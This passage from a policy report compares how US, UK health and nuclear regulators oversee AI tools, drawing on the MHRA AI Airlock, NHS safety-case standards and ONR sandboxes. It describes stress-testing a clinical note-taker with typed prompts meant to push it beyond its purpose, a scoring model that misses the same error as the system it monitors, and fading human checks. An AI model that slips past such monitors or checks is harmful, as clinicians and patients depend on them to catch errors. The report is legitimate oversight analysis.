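A sepsis model is harder to review. Even if it showed the doctor the patient's temperature, pulse and blood results, the doctor would not know how often it misses sepsis in that hospital. As with the grid detector, when the model misses a patient, the doctor has no recommendation to review. The Michigan researchers found the problem by comparing alerts with outcomes for thousands of hospital stays. A readable explanation can help a doctor catch a mistake about one patient, but it can't replace a test of the model's overall accuracy.

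### Faster access and the work left to clinicians

Supporters of lighter regulation argue that delay harms patients too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. A rural hospital without a specialist may benefit greatly from software that is worse than a specialist but better than what the hospital has now.

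The FDA's limited capacity strengthens this argument. Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency was struggling to keep up with AI devices. About 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025, and two former employees said that some reviewers' workload had nearly doubled. Excluding simple tools gives the remaining staff more time for dangerous ones. Paragon Health Institute (2025), a think tank, makes a similar argument about monitoring and would focus extra surveillance on devices that are both unpredictable and capable of serious harm.

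When the FDA stops reviewing software, much of the work of finding its mistakes moves to clinicians, who see one patient at a time and have little time to examine each recommendation. The exclusion could also leave doctors legally liable for the software's mistakes, because it depends on their ability to review the advice. Hospitals are better placed to measure the error rate but may lack the staff to do it. Manufacturers also have no duty to report injuries to the FDA when their software falls outside the device rules.

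The relaxation is therefore reasonable for slow decisions where the clinician can check all the reasoning behind a recommendation. It is much harder to defend for urgent warnings, or for tools whose main danger is missing a case. Developers of exempt software could reduce the risk by publishing their error rates and helping hospitals measure error rates locally, but the exclusion requires only that a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation.

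Generative AI will make the boundary harder to draw, because a chatbot can give a fluent explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to assess such devices before and after sale. Under the approach it describes, the FDA would grade devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be, much as EASA does for aircraft. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports that approach but wants the FDA to refine it. RAPS's *GenAI* reported that the paper drew more than 500 comments.

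Hospitals that build their own models are both developer and operator, as Uber was in Tempe. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He argues that the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. These centres have the data and specialists to test a model well, but they would be testing their own work, so the framework would need to include a reviewer from outside the hospital.

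## AI in the UK health service: paired duties, a regulatory sandbox and staged authorisation

American device law places no general duty on hospitals to find out how well an AI model works on their own patients, but English law comes closer to imposing one. A company that makes software for the National Health Service (NHS) must assess the software's clinical risks, and every NHS organisation that installs the software must assess them again for the way its own staff will use it. Across the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) separately regulates software that counts as a medical device.

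### Two safety cases for one product

In England, the standard DCB0129 sets out the manufacturer's duties, and DCB0160 sets out those of the organisation that deploys the product. Both standards have legal force under the Health and Social Care Act 2012 and apply whether or not the software is a medical device. Each organisation appoints a clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in digital safety. The officer oversees a hazard log, which records each hazard, its causes and effects, and the measures against it. The safety case builds on that log.

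| | Manufacturer (DCB0129) | Hospital (DCB0160) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical hazard | An AI note-taker invents a symptom | Doctors at the end of a long clinic sign its notes unread |
| Safety case | One for the product, which every customer can use | One for each hospital's own installation |
| When to revise it | After a change to the product or a reported incident | When the hospital installs, updates or retires the product |

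A hospital must have the manufacturer's safety case before it buys a product, and its own before it switches the product on. The hospital's case builds on the manufacturer's. Suppose the manufacturer relies mainly on doctors to catch invented symptoms by reading every note before they sign it. The hospital's safety officer then has to find out whether doctors with ten-minute appointments have time to do that. If they don't, the hospital can restrict the tool to quieter clinics or refuse it. Hospitals should also report incidents to the manufacturer, which then has to reconsider its safety case.

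This arrangement creates the questioning customer that Uber's test programme lacked. But no national body monitors whether hospitals do the work.

### How many products have both

For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests in early 2025 to 239 NHS organisations in England, asking about their digital products. The replies covered 14,747 installations. Most were in hospital trusts, and many were not AI. Among the installations for which organisations gave enough detail, 17.3% had both safety cases and 70.1% had neither. About three-quarters lacked the manufacturer's safety case, which a hospital is supposed to obtain before buying. One organisation said it did not ask for the document because suppliers should provide it by default.

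The figures are rough. Trusts reported anything from three products to 1,115, so they clearly counted in different ways. The study also counted safety cases without judging their quality, and some may be little more than filled-in templates. Two of the researchers have a commercial interest because they sell clinical-safety services. Even so, correcting for these problems would probably not raise the 17% figure above half. The typical organisation did somewhat better, with both documents for about 26% of its products, so organisations with long lists of products did worse, perhaps because they were less careful or because they counted more honestly.

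A product with missing paperwork may still be safe. Much of the backlog is old software, and a council of clinical safety officers has argued that systems with years of trouble-free use probably pose less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that faults can stay hidden for years. A coding error in one version of QRISK2, a calculator of heart-disease risk, went undiscovered from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people. Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* reports that the council's chair called the study's findings "alarming" but not surprising.

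Thirteen organisations, including a trust with 50 products, reported both safety cases for everything they used, so compliance is possible at a moderate scale. NHS England, the body that runs the service, was reviewing both standards in 2025, partly because of AI. Oskrochi and colleagues want the new versions to bring outside enforcement, a central database of manufacturers' safety cases, and better training for safety officers, who typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of instruction. Enforcement is the most important of these because hospitals have been able to ignore the present standards with few consequences.

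### The AI Airlock

The MHRA applies device regulations, derived in Great Britain from older EU directives, that largely assume a product stays the same. It needs to know where these rules fail for software that changes. Since 2024 it has run a sandbox, the AI Airlock, in which developers and officials try out the rules on real products. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers the second round, from April 2025 to March 2026. The programme received 51 applications, about three-quarters of them from small firms, and chose seven products: a note-taker, a weight-loss chatbot, a tool that summarises hospital stays, a detector of genetic eye disease, a skin-cancer triage tool and two programs that read tissue slides.

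All seven went through workshops in February 2026, where regulators, clinicians, patients and developers worked through invented scenarios. Three of the developers also ran their software on data for about five months. The MHRA calls part of this "real-world" testing, but the software ran separately from patient care, and none of the tests affected anyone's treatment.

The developers ran the tests and wrote up the results themselves, so the Airlock is more useful for finding gaps in the rules than for showing that any product is safe. An outside evaluator found that participants valued the open discussion, although some thought the workshops were too theoretical or dominated by people who already knew the regulations. Technical experts wanted 6 to 12 months for testing.

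### A note-taker that adds to what it heard

TORTUS, one of the three products with data tests, transcribes consultations. A language model then drafts the clinical note or referral letter, which the clinician must review before it enters the patient's record. During the Airlock, TORTUS was a Class I device, the lowest risk class, because its stated purpose was only to document consultations. Manufacturers certify most Class I devices themselves. Software meant to inform diagnosis or treatment may belong in a higher class, where an independent assessor, called an Approved Body, examines the evidence.

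The company wanted to know how often the software accidentally went beyond its intended scope. It calls this "scope drift", which is different from drift caused by changing data. In MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), the company describes how a program split each note into short passages and compared them with the transcript and anything the clinician had typed. When neither supported a passage, another language model judged whether the passage could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or any other clinical decision. If at least one unsupported passage could, the whole note counted as scope drift.

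TORTUS tested two safeguards. The Shell removes or rewrites statements that the consultation does not support. The Context Guardrail blocks typed requests for things outside the product's purpose, such as a likely diagnosis and treatment plan.

The simulated tests used mostly public recordings and transcripts of mock consultations. The engineers added a typed prompt to each one to try to make the software go wrong. For the other tests, TORTUS ran its software in the background on real consultations, with the safeguards on or off, while clinicians kept using the normal version. The table shows the share of notes with at least one unsupported passage that could affect care.

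| Safeguards on | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The Shell worked both in the simulation and on real notes. The Context Guardrail clearly helped in the simulation, but its effect on real notes was not statistically significant, because real users rarely typed the kind of request it targets. It may still be worth having against rare misuse, but a reviewer who had seen only the simulated results would have greatly overestimated its benefit in a safety case for everyday use.

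Even with both safeguards on, one in five real notes contained a passage that the judging model flagged as risky. Some errors that sound minor could mislead a later doctor. In the simulated set, for instance, the software wrote that the patient should seek help if symptoms got worse, which nobody had said. Anyone reading that note would assume that the patient had received the warning. In an affected note, about 6% of passages were flagged, so the clinician has to spot roughly one bad passage in 16, and most notes will contain none.

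These percentages depend heavily on the judging model, which can accept unsupported statements and reject supported ones. They also don't count omissions. A note that failed to mention a penicillin allergy could get a perfect score if everything it did contain was supported.

Under the UK device regulations, a product's class depends on what the manufacturer intends it to do, so software that accidentally invents content does not move into a higher class for that reason alone. TORTUS argues that intended purpose alone may be too weak a basis for classifying such software, and the results support this. TORTUS reports that its own product moved to Class IIa in June 2026. Class IIa involves an outside assessor, which rivals still in Class I do not have.

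A product can also move beyond its original purpose as features are added. Numan's weight-loss chatbot gives general advice on food and exercise, and workshop participants were comfortable treating that as a wellness product. They became less sure when a future version explained a patient's own blood results, and less sure again when it kept those results from month to month. They gave weight to disclaimers in abstract discussion, but cared more about what the product did once they saw concrete versions of it. A company that reviews each new feature separately could therefore end up with a medical device without intending to.

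### Swapping the model behind a hospital summary

NHS England entered its own product, Safe Summarisation, which drafts summaries of hospital stays for clinicians to accept, edit or rewrite. The product relies on a language model from an outside supplier, and suppliers retire old models, so NHS England will eventually have to replace the core of its product. NHS England drew up a change control plan covering new models, prompts and reference material, then tested it only on synthetic patient notes.

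In the main test, the team replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, having decided beforehand that no measure should get significantly worse. The new model's summaries were more complete and concise but less readable, apparently because they contained more information. Under a strict reading of the team's rule, the swap failed. The team concluded instead that the measures can detect a change but people have to judge what it means.

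That is a sensible comment on the metrics, but it weakens the gate, because a team that wants to use its new model can nearly always find a reason why a missed target does not matter. It would be better to decide in advance how much readability clinicians would give up for a more complete summary, and to have someone outside the team rule on borderline results.

Another test introduced an invented disease halfway through the data to see whether monitoring would detect it. Monitoring missed it because the summariser could still write a plausible summary from the surrounding symptoms, and the language model that scored the summaries had no more information about the disease than the summariser did. The scores fell only after the team removed the symptoms and other clues from the notes. EASA's plan to let one automated system supervise another carries the same risk that both systems will miss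 the same problem.

The score for completeness also varied widely when the team ran the same notes through the system 500 times. The team was more hopeful about a method in which clinicians write the questions that a good summary should answer (49 in this case). A language model answers each question twice, once from the full notes and once from the summary, and a mismatch suggests that something in the summary is missing or wrong. This method can catch omissions, which the TORTUS measure does not cover.

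Draft amendments to the UK device regulations, published in 2026, provide for change control plans, but only for products that an Approved Body oversees. NHS England intends to self-certify Safe Summarisation as Class I, so its change control plan would have no formal standing. NHS England could replace the model without asking an outside assessor, and no outside body would hold it to its pass marks. DCB0129 would still require it to update its safety case, but that standard is weakly enforced.

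### When clinicians stop checking

Both products rely on a clinician to catch the software's errors. The MHRA concluded from the Airlock that this safeguard can weaken over time, because people look less closely at a tool that is usually right. It therefore wants manufacturers to monitor human oversight throughout a product's life, as they would any other safety measure.

Over-reliance on AI tools is very plausible, given what accident investigators found about automation complacency after the Tempe crash, but the Airlock did not measure it. Workshop participants raised the concern while discussing TORTUS, which had scored 0.989 for accuracy on real notes, meaning that the consultation supported about 99% of the passages in them. NHS England had planned to test for over-reliance but dropped the test because it lacked time and established users.

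A related NHS England project tracked "edit depth", the number of changes a clinician makes before accepting a summary. This is easy to measure but hard to interpret. If edits fall by half over six months, clinicians may have stopped reading carefully, or the summaries may have improved. A drop in review time is also ambiguous, because people get faster with practice.

Planting errors would distinguish between the two explanations, as it would on the power grid, but in a hospital a planted error that nobody catches could end up in a patient's record. To prevent this, the hospital could use practice cases or have the software remove the error automatically before filing the note.

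Clinicians make errors too, and those in the programme acknowledged that they could not guarantee 99% accuracy in their own transcription. The MHRA's experts preferred to combine the number of errors with their severity, which makes sense because ten misspelled place names matter less than one wrong dose. In some tasks, a human check may even make the result worse. Octopath, one of the slide-reading programs, reportedly found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did. A chemical stain suggested that many of the extra cells were real, so a pathologist who deleted those would introduce errors.

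The developer of the skin-cancer tool raised the possibility of deliberately reducing clinicians' checks in stages under a change control plan. This is more transparent than letting the checks gradually lapse, because somebody has to produce evidence before each reduction. But reducing the checks could raise the risk considerably even if the model doesn't change, as could connecting the grid detector's alarm directly to the switch.

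The programme report makes 31 recommendations, nearly all to the MHRA, manufacturers and Approved Bodies. None is addressed specifically to hospitals, although one is for everybody involved. This follows from the MHRA's remit, but it leaves a gap, because hospitals decide how many patients each doctor sees and therefore how long the doctor has to read each note. DCB0160 is the natural place for a duty to measure whether doctors' checks still catch errors.

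### Which changes matter

The Airlock also found that statistical significance is different from clinical importance. A significance test checks whether chance could easily explain a difference, and the result depends on how much data there is.

Two invented cases show how statistical significance can differ from clinical importance. Suppose a note-taker makes errors in 1,100 of 100,000 notes one month and 1,250 of 100,000 the next. The increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, so it would set off an automatic alarm, even if all the extra errors were harmless misspellings. Now suppose an eye-disease detector identifies 45 of 50 patients with the disease one year and 40 of 50 the next. It has missed five more patients, but the difference would not be statistically significant on a standard test.

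The second problem affects Eye2Gene, the genetic eye-disease tool in the Airlock. It has few patients, and genetic tests often can't confirm which disease they have, so the developer may not know whether the software was right. In such situations, the manufacturer may have to act on a few worrying cases before the statistics are clear. Averages can also hide problems. A skin-cancer tool may do well overall but badly on darker skin. Octopath's workshop considered a model that detected about 91% of cases on average, above its 90% target, but whose results varied noticeably from week to week.

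The MHRA therefore asks manufacturers to justify their limits on clinical as well as statistical grounds. In practice, clinicians would have to say beforehand how large a decline would make them stop using the product, and the manufacturer would then work out how much data it needs to detect that decline.

### Learner plates for AI

In its best-known recommendation, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an independent body that the MHRA set up in September 2025, proposed authorising new AI models in stages. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the MHRA would first allow a new model to be used under "close supervision and tight guardrails", then authorise it more fully once it had proved safe and effective in practice. The Commission compared this to learner drivers in Britain, who display L-plates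 and drive under supervision until they pass a test.

The Airlock's results support this approach. The simulated consultations were misleading about one of TORTUS's safeguards, and synthetic notes could not show how tired clinicians behave. Some hazards will appear only in real clinics, and it is better to find them while a product is in five hospitals than when it is in 200.

The comparison with learner drivers is imperfect because a driving instructor concentrates on the learner, while a doctor supervising an AI note-taker is also treating the patient. The doctor may become less watchful just as the product approaches full authorisation, so somebody else should check a sample of its notes.

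Checking for fairly common errors is manageable. To be 95% confident that fewer than one note in 1,000 contains a serious fabrication, reviewers would need to check about 3,000 notes and find none. Ten family doctors who each see 30 patients a day would produce that many in two working weeks. At five minutes a note, the review would take 250 hours. Reviewers would also need recordings to compare the notes with, but TORTUS does not routinely keep them, to protect patients' privacy. A supervised stage would therefore need patients' permission to keep some recordings for a short time.

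These demands limit which hospitals could host early use. A suitable host would have its own DCB0160 safety case, a safety officer with time for the work, and staff who can check notes against recordings. Judging by the figures from Oskrochi and colleagues, many trusts would struggle to provide the safety case. But if only large teaching hospitals take part, the evidence may have little bearing on a small hospital with older computers and a different mix of patients. The MHRA could require at least one ordinary hospital among the hosts, with extra money for supervision.

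The Commission's other main recommendations apply throughout a product's life. It wants continuous monitoring rather than a single approval, stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, and a public way to look up a particular AI device's safety record, including incidents. It also proposes a proportionate way to tell patients when AI is involved in their care.

On duties, it called for shared responsibility across the health system, as HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports. Each task still needs an owner, and for a note-taker on L-plates a workable division might be:

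- **The manufacturer** sets the limits on errors in advance, measures invented and missing statements, and corrects faults.
- **The hospital** gives staff time to read the notes, checks a sample against recordings, and reports errors to the manufacturer and the MHRA.
- **The clinician** corrects the notes and reports serious mistakes, but does not have to estimate how often the software fails.
- **The MHRA** decides which products start, can stop them, and judges whether the evidence justifies fuller authorisation.

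This would give clinicians some protection against becoming the liability sink, because a doctor who missed one bad passage in 16 could point to the hospital's duty to provide the time and check a sample.

### Who gave evidence

The Commission's call for evidence ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and drew 761 responses. HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance. *AI in healthcare*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, summarised the responses as a call for significant reform but not a complete overhaul.

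The respondents were patients, clinicians, companies, academics and regulators who had heard about the exercise and chose to take part. Someone who has struggled with the rules, or been harmed by a product, has more reason to reply than a ward manager who is content with the rules. The 73% is therefore good evidence that many interested people are dissatisfied, but it is not an estimate of opinion among NHS staff or the public. People who call the framework insufficient may also want different remedies, since a patient might want stricter rules and a developer clearer ones.

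The Commission's other evidence included a nationally representative poll, which is a better guide to public opinion. In all, it gathered views from more than 12,000 people. MHRA's *Shaping the future of healthcare* (2026) describes roundtables with more than 30 organisations and 117 clinicians and representatives. The Health Foundation, a charity, held workshops with 78 members of the public, who put accuracy first and regarded human oversight as a critical condition for using AI. This creates a difficulty for the Commission, because public trust depends partly on human oversight, a safeguard that the Airlock expects to weaken. Telling patients that a doctor checks every note would mislead them unless somebody measures how well the doctor checks.

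### Reservations, and the government's response

The first reactions were mostly favourable, but many appeared in the MHRA's own announcement, which was unlikely to include harsh critics. The reactions still included some serious reservations.

The Health Foundation's chief executive, Jennifer Dixon, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale it now needs. This is the most important reservation, because continuous monitoring and staged authorisation ("L-plates") both add work for hospitals that often have not finished the safety cases they are already required to complete. The Commission would address this by making safeguards proportionate to risk, which helps with simple tools but does not provide staff for the difficult ones.

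ABHI, which represents medical technology companies, welcomed the recommendations but stressed the need for predictable regulation and a clearer path from approval to adoption. Staged authorisation could make planning harder if companies do not know how long the supervised stage will last or what they must show to leave it. California's driverless-car permits, by contrast, specify a number of miles. An equivalent for medical AI might be a minimum number of checked cases and a maximum rate of serious errors, set separately for each kind of product.

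The president of the Royal College of Radiologists said that gaps in the rules had kept AI from fulfilling its potential, and urged the government to act quickly. The Royal College of Pharmacy insisted that AI should support professional judgement, not replace it. Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair and England's Patient Safety Commissioner, said patients want this too, along with clear accountability when something goes wrong. She said the recommendations deliver it, but patients will be able to tell only once rules specify who must answer for each failure.

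Patients in the supervised stage would also face more uncertainty than those who come later. The Health Research Authority (HRA, 2026), which oversees health research in England, asked for clearer rules on when AI-related activities count as research. A hospital that uses an unproven model partly to collect evidence about it is doing something close to a trial, and trials normally need ethical review and the patient's consent. If L-plates let hospitals avoid those protections by calling the same activity "deployment", the scheme could damage the trust it is meant to build.

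When the recommendations came out on 10 September 2026, the government and the MHRA promised to consider them and respond formally. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare said a cross-government response would follow separately. The recommendations have no legal force, so L-plates need a decision by the MHRA, and probably new regulations, before a hospital can use them.

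## Nuclear power: the plant operator answers for everything

Nuclear law gives one organisation, the operator that holds the site's licence, prime responsibility for safety at the site. In English hospitals, by contrast, the manufacturer and the hospital each write a safety case for the same software. A nuclear operator keeps its responsibility even when it buys a product from another company. If a power station relies on software that misjudges the condition of a pipe, the operator has to answer to the regulator for it.

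### A duty that stays with the operator

The rule is the first of ten in the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006). Many countries use the IAEA's safety standards in their own regulations. According to teaching slides from Tokai University (2025), the operator cannot delegate its responsibility and must have the necessary skills, train its staff, and verify design and quality. An operator that loses its licence should normally keep the responsibility, according to the IAEA's *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations*. This makes sense because the radioactive material is still on the site.

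The main argument for the rule is that only the operator sees the whole plant. A company that sells software for monitoring pumps may not know what else depends on a particular pump, or how many people are on shift when it fails.

In Britain, the operator must also show that it has reduced risks to as low as reasonably practicable, which means taking every precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit. An operator that wants to use AI must therefore compare it with the alternatives, including conventional software and the existing manual method.

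### Buying a system that somebody else built

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator, expects an operator to be an "intelligent customer" that understands what it is buying and can judge whether it is good enough. ONR counts this among the operator's core safety capabilities. Contractors can do the work if the operator trains them and they follow its procedures, but the operator cannot rely on the seller's assurances alone.

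ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) warns that the nuclear sector has few people with the necessary AI skills. The operator needs staff who understand both the model and the plant, because a data scientist may not know which wrong readings are dangerous and a reactor engineer may not know why a model that works on one pump fails on another.

The operator also needs the developer's evidence, such as test results, known failures and the origin of the training data. Developers may refuse to share some of it to protect their intellectual property. ONR advises operators to settle these issues early, which is sensible because an operator has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. The contract should also cover updates, since evidence for the old version may not apply to the new one. A right to refuse an update would help, but only if the developer keeps supporting the old version.

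An operator can reject a product only if it has something else to use. One that has let its experienced inspectors go will find it hard to switch off the software that replaced them. ONR wants safety cases to cover this loss of skill, especially where people have to take over when the AI is unavailable.

### Grading by consequence and autonomy

In September 2024 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), ONR and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper contains principles, not binding requirements. It sorts AI systems by how much a failure could affect safety or security and by how much the system does without a person, much as EASA does for aircraft.

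| | People decide, with help from AI | AI decides, with little or no human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | The operator has the most freedom | The operator must maintain the model and control changes, because people have less time to correct mistakes |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | People must check outputs thoroughly before acting, for example when AI helps design or maintain safety systems | The AI must work properly, or sturdier systems must contain its failures, for example when AI optimises reactor control |

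The grid helps people think about risk but does not give a formula for calculating it. It can also make a system look safer than it is. The regulators give the example of an AI system that analyses maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. This looks like a low-consequence use because the turbine is not a reactor safety system, but a poorly maintained turbine may shut down unexpectedly more often, which can force the reactor to shut down too and puts extra demands on its safety systems.

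*Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for ONR, also takes into account whether anyone would notice the failure. It rates a failure with a minor effect on safety functions as low risk if conventional monitors or people can easily detect it, and as medium risk if they cannot. A failure with a significant effect is medium risk if they can easily detect it and high risk if they cannot. This addition is useful because a plausible wrong answer can mislead the people who are supposed to check it.

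### Keeping AI failures inside a conventional envelope

CNSC, ONR and NRC say that no method exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail, and that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance. They propose surrounding the AI with simpler equipment whose failures engineers understand.

Suppose an AI system sets the speed of a cooling pump. A conventional controller could reject any speed outside a range that engineers have shown to be safe, and a separate protection system could shut down the reactor if it overheated anyway. With both safeguards in place, the AI's mistakes could waste electricity but should not endanger the reactor.

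This fits how the industry already works. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that nuclear power and four other sectors combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of how likely other events are. AI is too opaque to provide such guarantees, so they must come from the conventional equipment.

Britain's first nuclear AI sandbox, in 2023, suggested a strict way to do the calculation. ONR and Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* advises operators to assume that the AI will fail wherever failure could have significant consequences. In a simple case:

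accidents per year = dangerous situations per year × probability that the AI fails × probability that the protection fails

If a plant has one dangerous situation a year and its protection fails once in 10,000 times, the operator sets the AI's failure probability to 1 and calculates one accident in 10,000 years. The operator may believe that the AI handles 99% of these situations correctly, but it cannot include that in the calculation.

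The turbine example shows how an operator could still get this wrong. If reduced maintenance raises the number of dangerous situations from one a year to three, the risk triples, even though the protection works as well as before. The operator therefore has to count the extra situations the AI could cause as well as the ones it fails to handle.

### Searching plant documents

Staff at a nuclear plant spend a lot of time searching its many procedures, drawings and incident reports. Pacific Gas and Electric announced in November 2024 that it would install an AI search tool, Atomic Canyon's Neutron Enterprise, at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. Adelard places chat-style assistants in its lowest risk category if their failures cannot affect the plant's safety functions.

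A technician might ask the tool how tightly to fasten the bolts on a valve and get a figure from an outdated procedure. If the tool links to the source and the technician opens the current procedure, the mistake wastes a minute. A technician who relies on the tool's summary could tighten the bolts incorrectly.

Missing documents are harder to notice. An engineer who asks whether a type of valve has failed before may get three reports when there are four, with nothing on the screen to indicate that one is missing. This matters little if the engineer is only reading for background. But if the engineer uses the answer to justify fewer inspections, the same search is no longer a low-consequence use of the software.

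### Advising on the condition of the plant

The 2023 sandbox considered AI that helps decide where to look for defects in a plant's structures. Human inspectors, supported by modelling, have about a 90% chance of detecting a defect. The AI could work as an adviser that recommends things to inspect, or as a supervisor, in which case inspectors skip whatever it clears.

Suppose a plant has ten serious defects, and inspectors who examine everything miss one on average. If an AI adviser only suggests extra checks, its mistakes mostly waste time. If an AI supervisor wrongly clears two of the defects, inspectors will find about seven of the other eight, leaving nearly three undetected. But a supervisor also reduces the number of inspections, which exposes inspectors to less radiation and frees them to examine riskier parts.

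A conventional safety envelope, which blocks dangerous outputs, offers little protection when AI inspects parts for defects. A controller can reject a dangerous pump speed, but it can't tell when "no defect found" is wrong, because that is also a normal answer. Only another inspection can reveal the error. ONR and the Environment Agency therefore recommend introducing such systems in phases, starting with an advisory role and with parts that do not affect safety. ONR considered it difficult to use machine learning as the main argument in a safety case for the most safety-significant parts.

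The following division applies the regulators' principles to both uses:

| | Document search | Advice on plant condition |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Show the source and revision date of each answer; announce model changes | Disclose the training data and the miss rate for each type of defect; freeze the model between approved updates |
| Operator | Include only approved documents; make staff open the current procedure before they act; test for missing results | Test on its own components; keep existing inspections during a trial; decide what to inspect |
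| Regulator | Check during ordinary inspections that staff follow the rules for using the tool | Examine the safety case before the operator cuts inspections; challenge the evidence |

The operator also has to protect its staff's freedom to disagree with the AI. Participants in the 2023 sandbox wanted users to distrust the AI at first, but expected that staff might eventually have to justify overruling it. An engineer who has to write a report each time will probably overrule the AI less often, including when it is wrong.

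### Britain's nuclear sandboxes

The other case in 2023 was a robot that handles highly radioactive material inside a sealed glovebox, where AI might make the arm hit the wall and cause a leak. Participants concluded that the key change for autonomous operation would be replacing the glovebox with a container strong enough to withstand the arm's maximum force. This follows the ISO/IEC preference for changing the product first, and it works no matter how the AI fails. They also recommended locking the algorithm so that it cannot keep learning in use.

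The second sandbox ran from September 2025 to March 2026 and involved more than 20 people from ten organisations, according to ONR (2026). It consisted of workshops based on mock safety cases, so, unlike the MHRA's AI Airlock, it produced no new test data.

Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station want AI to read X-ray images of welds before a radiographer does. The radiographer would then review every image in which the AI found a serious defect, but only a sample of those it had cleared. The target is the current industry standard, a 90% chance of detecting a serious defect, shown with 95% confidence. A developer could meet it by showing that the AI detects all of 29 representative test defects.

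The sample would be a weak safeguard because it would catch few individual mistakes, though sampling can reveal a large decline in performance over time. If 10,000 images include 100 serious defects and the AI misses ten, a radiographer who checks 5% of the cleared images has about a 60% chance of seeing none of the ten.

Another weakness is that the developers trained and tested the models only on images of defects, so the tests cannot show how often the AI would flag a sound weld. Too many false alarms would reduce the estimated saving of £20 million for a typical new plant.

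The other topic was nuclear waste, including AI that picks out particular items by sight so that the operator can separate more radioactive waste from less radioactive waste. The AI finds about 80% of these items, while the existing manual process sends nothing to the wrong place. A conventional gamma-ray detector then checks the items the AI has picked, so it can catch wrong picks but not items the AI overlooks. Overlooked items cost money if they stay with the more radioactive waste, and could become a safety problem if they leave with the less radioactive waste.

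ONR found no fundamental reason these uses would be incompatible with British rules, but this is not a formal regulatory position, and compatibility depends on the detailed designs. It advises operators to start with stricter controls and relax them as evidence accumulates, which may require designing the facility to allow such changes. ONR also concluded that Britain's goal-based rules suit AI better than prescriptive ones. The sandbox is weak evidence for that, because ONR was assessing its own system and did not try the same cases under prescriptive rules.

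### Few systems in use, and little new guidance

ONR reported in April 2026 that operators had made only limited use of AI in live operations, particularly for safety-related functions. Adelard considers the British industry to be early in the first of three phases. It expects regulators to accept the first AI systems for undemanding safety roles in the second phase, within about one to five years, and to accept systems in control rooms only in the third, within about three to ten years. The pace will depend on how much the industry wants AI and how quickly research advances.

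In 2024 the NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides and found them generally sufficient for AI, though some areas may need clarification. It is also working with French and German organisations on how regulators can use language-processing software, for example to classify reports of incidents at plants. ONR is chairing work on an IAEA document about AI safety and security, which was still in preparation in April 2026.

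### Knowledge that only the developer has

Because the plant operator answers for every hazard, it cannot claim that one was somebody else's job. If the developer's tests do not cover the plant's older welds, the operator must get more tests done, inspect those welds itself or not use the AI on them.

But making the operator responsible does not give it the information it needs. It can switch off a model it has bought, but it may be unable to find out what data the model was trained on or why it fails. Access to code can be difficult, according to the 2023 sandbox. A large AI company may also care little about losing one power station as a customer, which weakens the operator's threat to buy elsewhere.

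There is little evidence yet on whether operators can get what they need from an outside developer. The second sandbox hardly tested this, because the weld system and one of the waste systems are in-house projects, and ONR acknowledges that the short timetable limited the chance to involve suppliers.

The regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) say an operator must obtain enough evidence to understand how the AI could fail, and must rely on other safeguards for whatever it cannot prove. They accept that some uses will be very hard to justify because the consequences of failure are so severe. This approach works well for the cooling pump, where a conventional controller can provide the protection. For advice on plant condition, it means the operator must keep most of the inspections that the AI was supposed to replace, and so loses much of the saving.

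A single operator responsible for safety also needs someone outside to question it. Uber controlled nearly all the safeguards in Tempe and still removed several. The IAEA's advisory group on nuclear safety considers a strong regulator and strong stakeholders necessary alongside a strong operator.

Even a capable operator and regulator may not hear about a fault that the developer finds at another plant. American law requires companies that supply basic safety components to report serious defects to the NRC, but AI that only gives advice may fall outside that rule. Operators can still learn of such faults by requiring developers to tell every customer when the model fails at one plant.
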